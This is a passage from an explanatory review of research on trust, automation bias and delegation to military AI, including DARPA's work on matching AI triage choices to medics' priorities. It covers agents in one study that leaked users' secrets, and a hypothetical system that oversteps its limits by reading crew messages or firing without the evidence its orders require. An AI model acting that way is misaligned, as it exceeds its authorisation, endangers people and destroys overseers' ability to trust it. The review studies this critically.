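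The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing, while the civilians switched almost equally often for both. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but it did not help the cadets here because both advisers were right equally often.

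The experiment can't show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the civilians came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues argue that the dates matter little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed since 2022. The cadets' lessons about AI are not an obvious explanation either, because knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for the other differences.

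Even if training is the cause, most soldiers have not had it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### Soldiers who discount the machine

The largest experiments on soldiers found aversion to AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of an AI system that armed forces use to choose targets (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, according to one of the researchers (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). The gap was widest when the strike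 would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

This experiment compared the machine with a human officer, whereas Holbrook's compared it with the correct answer. Soldiers who approved bad strikes equally often whether an officer or a machine recommended them would show no automation bias by the Israeli measure. A lower approval rate for the AI's recommendations also doesn't show that the soldiers were wrong to hesitate. The extra caution would let some real threats escape if the AI's recommendations were as good as the officers', but it would save civilians if they were worse. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

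Australian cadets ignored the AI labels altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets protect a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 short films of a stranger approaching or walking past, and clicked to shoot if the stranger showed hostile intent. Some films had labels, like those of an AI vision system, that correctly identified what was on the screen, such as a rifle or a camera. Others had wrong labels or none.

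The labels, whether right or wrong, had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they could see not to rely on the labels. A cadet who can plainly see a camera has little reason to trust a label identifying it as a rifle. With only 81 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Officers with much more experience say their trust depends on what the AI does and how well it does it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate how far they would trust AI in an imagined war against an equally powerful enemy. Each officer read nine scenarios that randomly varied nine features, including the AI's purpose, its precision, its freedom from human control and the number of civilians killed. Because the features varied independently,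 Lushenko could estimate each one's effect separately.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control over it or international rules governed it. These preferences are reasonable, but the officers never had to accept or reject any advice. As Ranes and colleagues found with Army aviators, stated trust may not predict what people do.

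### Advice about whose lives to save

Unlike the identification tasks, the dilemma in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) had no right answer. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then chose between five options in an imagined war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. The assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and they chose again. It then advised them to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and they chose a third time.

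After the advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 returned to their original choice. Although one cadet with a robot adviser wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", cadets with a robot adviser changed their choices about as often as those with a human one.

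The two rates are almost identical, at 49% and 48%, but with so few cadets the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again. This is unlikely to explain most of the changes, because more than half of all the cadets changed their choice after the second round of advice, and all who did moved towards protecting civilians, as the assistant had recommended.

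These changes suggest that the way a system presents a choice could shift a commander's priorities, even if she firmly believes that those priorities are hers to set. They don't count as automation bias, because there was no correct option.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict partly because the studies calculate switching rates differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant, and reported rates of 58% and 67%. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents switched in 23% of all trials in which they received advice. In their aircraft task, an adviser who was right at random would have contradicted the respondent about half the time. If nearly all the switches followed a contradiction, as they did with Holbrook's robot, respondents switched after up to 46% of contradictions. On the same assumptions, the cadets, who switched in 14% of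 trials with advice, did so after up to 28% of contradictions.

| Experiment | Evidence available | Right without advice | Switched when contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | Memory of a brief image | 72% | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online adults | Memory of a brief image | 65% | 67% |
| Horowitz and Kahn, public | Partly hidden aircraft | 53% (practice) | Up to 46% |
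| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Partly hidden aircraft | 77% (practice) | Up to 28% |

How well participants could check the advice may explain much of the remaining difference. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice. The people identifying aircraft could still look at some features, and the Australian cadets, who ignored the labels, could see the person and the object.

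Horowitz and Kahn's results offer only weak support for this. In their harder trials, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could fully check the AI's advice, yet respondents switched their answers after receiving it only about 3.5 percentage points more often. This is possibly because most of them couldn't check the advice in the easier trials either. In the practice trials, they had averaged 53%, barely better than guessing, even with a clear view and no time limit.

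Participants' skill and the description of the AI also mattered, but only slightly. Each extra correct answer during practice lowered switching after AI advice by about one percentage point, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than two points. Holbrook's robot may have been more persuasive because it argued with participants, repeating its objection just before the decision to fire if they had not changed their minds.

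The lack of feedback probably increased reliance in all the experiments with random advice. People would soon stop trusting a robot that is wrong in about six of 12 trials if they learned the right answers. Practice with feedback, like the exercises the commander could arrange with her instructors, would therefore protect her from relying on a system as bad as Holbrook's robot.

It might not protect her against a system that fails only occasionally. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. None of these experiments tested a system that rarely fails, because their advisers were wrong so often. The commander's system rarely errs in tested conditions, so she could work with it for months before seeing it make a serious mistake.

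### Experienced commanders and real authority

Most of the participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and their decisions could not kill anyone. A real commander has more practice, but she also has to live with the result and answer to her superiors for it. It is hard to know whether fear of blame would make her check more carefully or make her follow the machine so that part of the blame would fall on it. Real crews have made both kinds of error. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong identification, and the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data.

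The experiments also did not test the kind of automation bias in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If the commander's system wrongly classed an attacker as an airliner and gave no warning, she would have to notice the danger herself. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because their participants always answered before the advice arrived.

Every participant made the final decision themselves. The Israeli soldiers hesitated to approve strikes based on information from an AI, but nobody asked them whether they would let the AI approve strikes by itself.

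### When a person and an AI do better together

A commander cannot count on herself and the system to correct each other's mistakes. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, pairs of people and AI systems did worse than the better of the two working alone. Lushenko cites this result as a warning to armed forces. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

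A likely reason is that people who are better at a task than the machine can also tell when the machine is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, more pairs would now do better by letting the machine decide alone. Berger and colleagues' later tie-breaking method avoids part of the problem because the person doesn't see the machine's answer first.

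The commander's own figures follow the same pattern. Her veto leads to more deaths in tested conditions, where the system alone does better than she would, and fewer in untested conditions, where it does worse.

Those figures assume that she uses her veto whenever she disagrees with the system. If she instead gave in 58% of the time, as Holbrook's students did, expected deaths with the veto in untested conditions would rise from 3.96 to about 5.6, because she would allow more than half of the shots at airliners that she would otherwise have stopped. In tested conditions, expected deaths would fall from 3.48 to about 2.6, because most of the shots she blocks there are at real attackers.

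## Whether people delegate more to an AI that shares their priorities

A commander who trusts her system to identify aircraft may still hesitate to let it fire, because she doesn't know whether it would weigh passengers' lives against her crew's as she would. DARPA, the American military's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to find out whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their priorities.

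The In the Moment programme has mostly studied battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. According to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), it deals with decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted experts disagree. Researchers therefore can't test the AI by counting its correct answers. They borrowed a method from medical imaging, where radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ. If a computer's outline consistently falls within the range of outlines that experts draw, researchers count it as comparable to theirs. The programme similarly compares an AI's choices with those of trusted medics.

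*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) uses "trust" to mean a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. Lee and See would call that an intention rather than trust. Participants in the programme's experiments answer separate questions about trust and delegation, so the two are easy to distinguish.

### Matching an AI to a medic

DARPA calls the priorities it measures decision-making attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes an attribute as something that shapes an expert's difficult decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". There is no fixed list. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested four:

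- Merit focus is how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone prioritises patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- Search or stay is how far someone prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the ones they have found.

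Researchers first give the medic a series of dilemmas. In the dataset described in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), each possible answer is labeled high or low on an attribute, and most dilemmas test one attribute at a time. The medic's answers form a profile.

The next step is to use a language model to make decisions that match that profile. Kitware, a DARPA contractor, describes its method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's profile.

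Suppose a medic has one unit of blood and two soldiers who need it equally badly after a truck crash. The driver belongs to the medic's own unit and caused the crash by speeding. The passenger belongs to another unit and did nothing wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, treating the driver first scores 1 for affiliation and 0 for merit, while treating the passenger first scores 0 for affiliation and 1 for merit. The AI can then measure the straight-line distance between each option and the medic's profile:

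| Medic's profile | Distance to treating the driver | Distance to treating the passenger | AI treats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation 0.7, merit 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | Driver |
| Affiliation 0.3, merit 0.8 | 1.06 | 0.36 | Passenger |

The same AI would give the blood to different soldiers depending on whose profile it had, even though both medics agreed about the injuries.

A simpler method is to describe the desired priorities in the model's instructions. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which the casualties are a thief and a person who tried to stop him. When its instructions called for a strong emphasis on moral desert, the model first treated the person who had intervened, because that person had more "moral merit".

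Researchers then score how well the AI's choices match the medic's. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two patterns of choices differ. If *P* is the medic's pattern, *Q* is the AI's, and *M* is the average of the two,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

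where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the average predicts each pattern. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. If a medic favours their own unit in 80% of dilemmas, an AI that does so in 50% is 0.07 away, and one that does so in 20% is 0.28 away.

An AI can match a medic's overall pattern of choices exactly and still often disagree with the medic about individual dilemmas. If each favours the medic's unit in 80% of dilemmas, independently of the other, they will make the same choice only 68% of the time. A good score for matching the pattern is therefore weaker reassurance about any one casualty than it may seem.

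Finally, the researchers show the medic several decision-makers' decisions and ask how much the medic trusts each decision-maker and which one the medic would delegate to. In their studies, Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was a person or an AI.

### What the military medical staff chose

McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. For each participant, the researchers picked the AI profiles that matched best and worst. Participants also saw decisions by a baseline AI that had no profile.

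Participants trusted better-matched systems more, but only slightly. The correlation between match and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. If two ratings were picked at random, the one for the better-matched system would be higher about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results for delegation look much stronger. When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. Each one-point increase in the match score multiplied the odds of preferring it by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

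These results are compatible because a forced choice records which system someone prefers, but not by how much. A medic who rated the matched AI 3.1 out of 5 and the baseline 3.0 would choose the matched AI every time, while trusting it hardly any more. A forced choice also has each person compare both systems, so the result isn't skewed by people who give everyone high ratings. The 85% is good evidence that medics notice and like an AI that decides as they do, but poor evidence that the match makes them trust it much more.

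The weak correlation may understate the real relationship, because a short series of dilemmas measures someone's priorities only roughly. Cohn and colleagues estimate that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 dilemmas per scenario, but used far fewer. But McVay and colleagues deliberately showed participants very good and very bad matches, which should have made any effect easier to see.

Earlier results were less consistent. Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, on how highly they prioritised two other attributes: saving the most lives and patients' later quality of life. How closely the AI's priorities matched the participant's did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then made the dilemmas clearer, partly by adding a severity score for each injury, and ran another study, in which the match predicted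 trust and delegation for the number of lives saved but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new measure of priorities, the match was predictive for both attributes. Trying another method after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, though the new method may well be better. The study by McVay and colleagues is more convincing because it found the relationship with different attributes.

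*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal paper, reports two studies in which closer alignment between a person's decision-making attributes and an AI's predicted more trust and delegation. The first covered six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario, and the second used more medically realistic cases and two kinds of AI decision-maker.

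The profiles also seem to reflect how medics behave. McVay and colleagues put participants in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move around and treat people as they liked. Participants' earlier answers predicted the order in which they treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they reacted to a threat.

### Explanations and shared goals

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with 263 civilians without medical training. Participants made triage choices, then saw a simulated decision-maker's choices in very similar cases and rated how much they trusted it. Some could read an explanation by pressing a button, others saw one automatically, and the rest got none.

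Among people with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker made the same choice they did. The overall correlations were again weak, at 0.15 for participants from Reddit and 0.22 for those from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The pilot measured only trust, so it can't show whether people would have delegated more.

Compared with having the button, getting no explanation in Smith and colleagues' pilot lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36% when the decision-maker had disagreed with the participant and by about 10% when it had agreed. These estimates suggest that explanations helped more after disagreement, although the paper concludes that they helped most after agreement. None of the effects of explanations was statistically significant, so the pilot doesn't settle whether a matched AI needs to explain itself less.

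Lee's (2024) master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, found a far larger effect on delegation. Lee asked 132 people to act as a doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had points for profit, the doctor–patient relationship and the severity of their condition. Participants had to get as many points as possible while keeping the relationship total at least 10 points above the profit total. After choosing, they could keep their own selection or switch to one from a collaborator, which Lee described as either a person or an automated system.

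When the collaborator shared the goals of the task, 39 of 66 participants delegated to it. When it didn't, none of 66 did.

However, the collaborator with different goals had also broken the rule about relationship points, and the clinic would lose 10% of its clients for every point it fell short. Participants could see this from the totals, so they had good reason to reject the answer even if they didn't care about the collaborator's goals. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of different priorities from the effect of failing at the task.

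Some participants also didn't hold the goals they supposedly shared with the AI. Lee found that 42 of the 132 participants had adopted goals of their own, and 38 of those 42 put the sickest patients first, although the instructions didn't ask them to. Several said that health care required this. An AI that follows its official goals perfectly may therefore still not share its user's goals.

Twenty-four people delegated to a supposed human and 15 to a machine. Lee reports no significant difference, but the test compared only these two counts and left out the people who refused. If the groups were equal in size, 73% delegated to the human and 45% to the machine, and the difference would be significant by a standard test of those rates. Some participants said they had delegated to spare the human collaborator's feelings or help their career, reasons that would not apply to a machine.

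### Medics who did not know it was an AI

In October 2025 Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, worked with DARPA to run trials of the programme's methods with British medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The medics answered dilemmas at a desk and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from March 2026, describes the trials but gives no results.

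Hiding the AI's identity prevents participants' feelings about machines from obscuring the effect of matching, but a real medic would know which decisions came from an AI. The Israeli soldiers who were less willing to approve strikes on an AI's information, and Lee's participants, both suggest that this knowledge could matter at least as much as shared priorities. A medic who accepts an anonymous colleague's decisions may still refuse to let a machine make the same ones.

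Participants in the American study also could not refuse both systems when they chose between the matched AI and the baseline. Even if six in ten had preferred to make every decision themselves, they would have had to pick one, and participants could still have chosen the matched AI 85% of the time. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional for comparison, which would help, but medics also need the option to choose none of them.

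In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, with replies from three AI advisers based on each person's own values. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when considering whom to consult on a new task, but in 38% when considering letting one act for them, although one adviser shared both the decision their values favoured and the reasons for it. People may be even more reluctant when the action could kill someone.

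Park and colleagues also found that, when choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of their own decision. That preference weakened when they thought about giving the advisers tasks.

An AI's reasons matter for delegation because they help people predict what it will do next. One AI might treat a medic's comrade first because he is a comrade, and another because he is closest. Both would make the same choice until the comrade was lying further away than someone else. Participants in the studies by Cohn and colleagues saw only decisions, so they couldn't have told these systems apart.

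### Whether people should delegate to a matched AI

Even if medics delegate more to an AI that shares their priorities, they may be wrong to. Doing so can be reasonable when two systems are equally accurate and the decision has no right answer, because the medic gets the choice she would have made herself, only faster. But a system that shares a commander's values exactly can still misidentify aircraft in conditions nobody has tested.

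Sharing priorities with an AI could also make people less careful. Park and colleagues cite evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A medic who approves of ten choices an AI makes may assume that it can also read a pulse correctly, even though those choices are not evidence that it can.

An AI matched to its user's priorities may also copy the user's mistakes. Suppose a medic treats soldiers from her own unit first in eight dilemmas out of ten. She may deliberately favor them out of loyalty, or she may wrongly think they are more badly hurt because she finds them easier to understand. Her answers look the same either way, so an AI fitted to them would reproduce her error as if it were a principle. The injury scores that Cohn and colleagues added should reduce this problem by making it harder to misjudge who is worse off. But they can't remove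 prejudice, which may affect her choices even when she has all the facts.

A medic and an AI that share blind spots are also poor checks on each other's decisions, just as the commander's veto was less useful when her errors overlapped with the system's.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* makes a general version of this objection. It argues that developers could train AI to share almost anyone's values but shouldn't, because some values lead to bad results. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, and would let AI systems vary only where legitimate values conflict. *From Talk to Triage* defends matching AI to particular users and tasks, such as medical triage, arguing that no single set of values suits every situation. The two positions are compatible if matching applies only to choices that meet the minimum standard.

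An AI that shares a medic's priorities may not share those of the casualties. People often appoint a relative who shares their values to make medical decisions for them if they fall unconscious. That is sensible because the relative decides only about the person who appointed them, whereas a medic's matched AI applies the medic's values to other people's lives. McVay and colleagues suggest a future use that avoids this problem, in which an AI would help bring patients' own treatment priorities into medical decisions.

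### Favouring one's own unit

Some of the priorities in the programme's dilemmas also conflict with the law. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects wounded and sick soldiers on all sides, provides that "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". A medic, or an AI that copies the medic's priorities, breaks this rule by treating a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded prisoner.

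Affiliation focus and merit focus are both non-medical reasons for treating one casualty before another. The other two attributes are easier to defend. Competent medics can reasonably disagree about how much danger to accept, or when to stop treating the casualties in front of them and look for others, without ranking anyone by unit or blame.

The Convention doesn't make an exception for casualties with equal medical needs. This counts against one possible defence of the programme, that its dilemmas begin where medical reasons no longer decide who is treated first. Dstl describes the British affiliation dilemma, for example, as a choice between people with comparable injuries. A medic could settle such a tie by treating the nearest casualty or tossing a coin. In the truck crash, a medic who gave no weight to affiliation or merit would be at a distance of exactly 1 from both options, so an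 AI with that profile would need a similar neutral rule to choose between them.

Favouritism also does more harm when software spreads it. Dstl hopes that one experienced medic's principles could guide many practitioners and speed up the treatment of large groups. If that medic favours their own regiment, every practitioner using the system could favour that regiment too. Military medics already feel divided between their patients and their armed force, a "dual loyalty" problem that *Military Healthcare Ethics* describes as central to the field.

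DARPA has anticipated some of these objections. Its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) names two institutions that bring legal and ethical experts into the research. It also reports that Turek, who then managed the programme, expected it to support both fully automated systems and ones that people could override. An override would let a medic correct an unlawful choice, provided she noticed it and didn't share the preference behind it. Fully automated systems lack that protection, and Kitware says the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims for delegation with the human off the loop.

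Measuring a medic's preference doesn't require copying it in the AI. If her profile shows strong favouritism, her superiors could retrain her, or set the AI's affiliation focus to zero while still matching her on how long to search for casualties. The AI would then match her less closely, so if DARPA's hypothesis is right, she would be less willing to delegate to it. The medics with the strongest unlawful preferences would be the most reluctant to use a lawful system. That reluctance seems acceptable, since the measured effect on trust is small.

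The commander's superiors set some of her priorities, including how much risk to airliners she may accept. A commander's intent also changes between situations, which Turek gave as one reason not to build fixed risk values into military AI. Her system should follow the orders she has been given, and match her own judgement only where those orders leave the choice to her. Even then, somebody would have to measure and store how she ranks other people's lives, which she might reasonably consider private.

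## How a perceived breach of privacy changes trust

Besides a profile of how the commander ranks other people's lives, an AI teammate might track her crew's fatigue, stress and location, or read their messages. Some of this monitoring could save lives. Bovens, van Baarle and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical dimension of personal health monitoring in the armed forces*, point out that wearable sensors can help prevent heat illness, which is sometimes fatal, and detect a lack of sleep, which makes soldiers perform much worse. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, proposes giving each fighter pilot a "digital twin", a computer model that would use the pilot's past readings to forecast problems such as overload. The aircraft's software could then simplify the display or suggest moving a task elsewhere.

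However, readings from body sensors are hard to interpret. Midwood notes that heart rate, brain activity and eye movements can each reflect several different processes. A message complaining of a third night without sleep is much clearer evidence of tiredness, so engineers who want a system to estimate it have an obvious reason to use the crew's messages.

### Information outside its setting

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that such a use is a breach when someone gathers or passes on information in a way that violates the norms of the setting it comes from. On this theory, people can share information without losing privacy. For example, tenants lose no privacy when they tell landlords about their finances, nor do taxpayers when they report their earnings, because everyone expects that information to go there.

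In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum lists five things that define a flow of information: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose a crew member writes to her sister that she can't sleep, and the system reads the message and reports a fatigue score to the commander. The information is still about the crew member, but the other four things have changed. The sender is now a machine, the recipient is her superior, a private worry has become a measure of fitness for duty, and she no longer knows who is reading. If she had told the base doctor, and the doctor had declared her unfit, the commander would have learned much the same thing without any breach.

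The system could also breach privacy without opening any messages. The crew may accept the network recording when each message is sent so that technicians can fix faults. If the system uses those times to work out how long each person slept, it produces health information that nobody gave it. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for the original data are enough to cover inferences from that data, and warns that raw signals such as mouse clicks can fall outside privacy norms altogether because they seem meaningless.

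A new flow of information can be acceptable. Nissenbaum judges it partly by whether it serves the purposes of the setting, and a fatigue check before a night shift at the missile controls clearly serves those of an air-defence base. The armed forces could introduce such a check openly and still forbid anyone to read letters home.

Nissenbaum argues that a practice can violate privacy even when people are told about it and can refuse, and soldiers often can't refuse. Bovens and colleagues list voluntariness among the concerns in their review. They also describe an earlier interview study in which soldiers seemed inclined to give up privacy more easily than civilians, partly because they thought their organisation needed them to. An order to wear a sleep tracker may be legitimate, but a soldier who obeys it has not necessarily agreed to be tracked, and she has not agreed to let anyone read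 her messages.

### An experiment with people's own secrets

Trust depends on the privacy breach people perceive, which may differ from what actually happened. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, studied both perceived and actual breaches with 450 people in the United States. Each participant supplied three facts they would need in a work meeting or a family discussion about travel, and three they wouldn't want the others there to know. An AI agent then spoke for them in an online chat with simulated colleagues or relatives.

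Some agents had all six facts, some had only the three harmless ones, and some had none. The agents also differed in autonomy. Some needed the participant's approval for every message, some sent every message without asking, and some asked only when they detected something sensitive.

Every agent that had all six facts, secrets included, put at least one secret into a message. Among participants who approved each message, trust in these agents was 0.88 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than trust in agents that had only the harmless facts. The gap was about the same when the agent sent every message itself, but shrank to 0.16 points when the agent asked before sending anything sensitive. Asking first therefore seems to protect trust, provided that the agent recognises sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues replaced 11 participants whose agents had missed secrets and never given a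 correct warning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to trust when detection fails completely.

Of the participants whose secrets appeared in the messages, 37% said the messages contained nothing sensitive. In the other groups, 4–6% thought they had seen something sensitive, although the agent had disclosed none of the secrets they had listed. If people who missed the leak lost no trust, those who noticed it must have lost about one and a half points on average, much more than the group as a whole.

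Crew members may go on trusting a system that read their messages because they haven't heard that it did. A rumour that it read every message could also destroy their trust, even if it only counted the messages. The commander needs to find out which it did before she changes her own opinion of the system.

The experiment only partly matches her situation. The participants had told the agent their secrets themselves and risked embarrassment at most. Nobody asked them whether they would trust the same agent with an unrelated decision about people's lives.

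### Why one breach can count for so much

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divide trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is skill at the task, benevolence is concern for the other person's interests, and integrity is keeping to principles the other person accepts. A commander learns about a system's ability when it mistakes an airliner for an attacker in an exercise, but about its integrity, or the integrity of the people who set it up, when it reads private messages.

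A commander usually learns little from one mistake of skill, because she expects a few. If the system has fired at four of 100 practice airliners, firing at the next one raises its error rate from 4% to about 5%. She can learn far more from a breach of privacy if systems that stay within their limits hardly ever commit one.

Suppose that before the discovery she put the chance that the system oversteps its limits at 5%. Overstepping systems read private messages half the time, and other systems do so 2% of the time through error, such as a wrong setting. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 overstep, and 25 of those read messages. Of the 950 others, 19 read messages. The chance that a system caught reading messages is an overstepping one is therefore

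(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.025 / 0.044 ≈ 57%

That leaves a 43% chance of an innocent error. The result depends heavily on how common such errors are. If 10% of the systems that respect their limits read messages by mistake, the chance of overstepping would rise to only 21%.

Suppose she then finds that headquarters authorised the reading and didn't tell the crew. A system that oversteps would always carry out such an instruction silently. Half of the other systems would do the same, and the rest would first ask whether the crew knew. On those figures, the chance that her system oversteps rises only from 5% to about 10%, and she should direct much of her suspicion at headquarters instead. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers say whether they are measuring trust in the AI, in human teammates, in the whole team or in the organisation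 that uses the system.

How much this matters for the aircraft depends on how a system that oversteps its limits would use missiles. In tested conditions, the commander should let the system act alone if its false-alarm rate is below about 10%, and otherwise keep her veto. Suppose a system that respects its limits fires at 4% of airliners, as in the exercises. Suppose also that an overstepping system detects just as many attackers but fires at more airliners, perhaps because it doesn't wait for all the evidence its orders require. The last column shows how many airliners the overstepping system would have to fire at before the veto became the better choice.

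| What she knows | Chance that the system oversteps | Share of airliners an overstepping system must fire at to justify the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the messages | 5% | No share is high enough |
| It read them without authorisation | 57% | More than 14% |
| Headquarters secretly authorised it | 10% | More than 65% |

Before the commander discovers that the system has read something without authorisation, she should let it act alone even if a system that oversteps would fire at every airliner, because hers is very unlikely to be one. After the discovery, she should stop letting it act alone if she suspects that such a system would fire at even one airliner in seven.

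### Theft, clumsiness and deliberate risk

Of these experiments, only Zhang's tests a breach of privacy directly. The others involve stolen points, broken promises or unethical orders, and their results apply to the commander only if people react to a privacy breach in much the same way. *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* offers some support for that assumption. People read about an AI teammate that recommended breaking various ethical principles, and their trust depended on whether its recommendation broke a principle, but not on which one.

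*Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (Clark, 2018), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, compared a breach of integrity with a mistake of skill. A talk on the same experiment, *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* (2018), describes how 106 participants earned points by searching images and could invest them with an AI teammate called BRIAN. BRIAN lost all the invested points by mistake for some participants and stole them from others. Participants reported significantly less trust after the theft.

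People's stated trust matched the amount they invested more closely than it matched their willingness to rely on BRIAN. After a breach, a commander might similarly keep following her system's advice because it is still useful, but become less willing to entrust anything valuable to it. That would matter for delegation, though losing points is a weak proxy for losing lives.

Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues found no such difference in behaviour in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022). Participants lent real money to a human or robot partner, who used it to earn more in a maze. The partner then either played badly, collected rewards that it could not share, or returned less than it had promised. Participants got the same amount back in all three cases. They lent less afterwards, but the type of violation made no significant difference. With only 44 people spread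 over six groups, however, the study could easily have missed a difference, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small.

A deliberate choice may do more lasting harm to trust than a mistake. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students follow a guide on two simulated reconnaissance missions. The guide was a robot for half the students and a human soldier for the rest. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The guide then said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 at three points.

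| Rating | Guide's explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Deliberate choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Deliberate choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Deliberate choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

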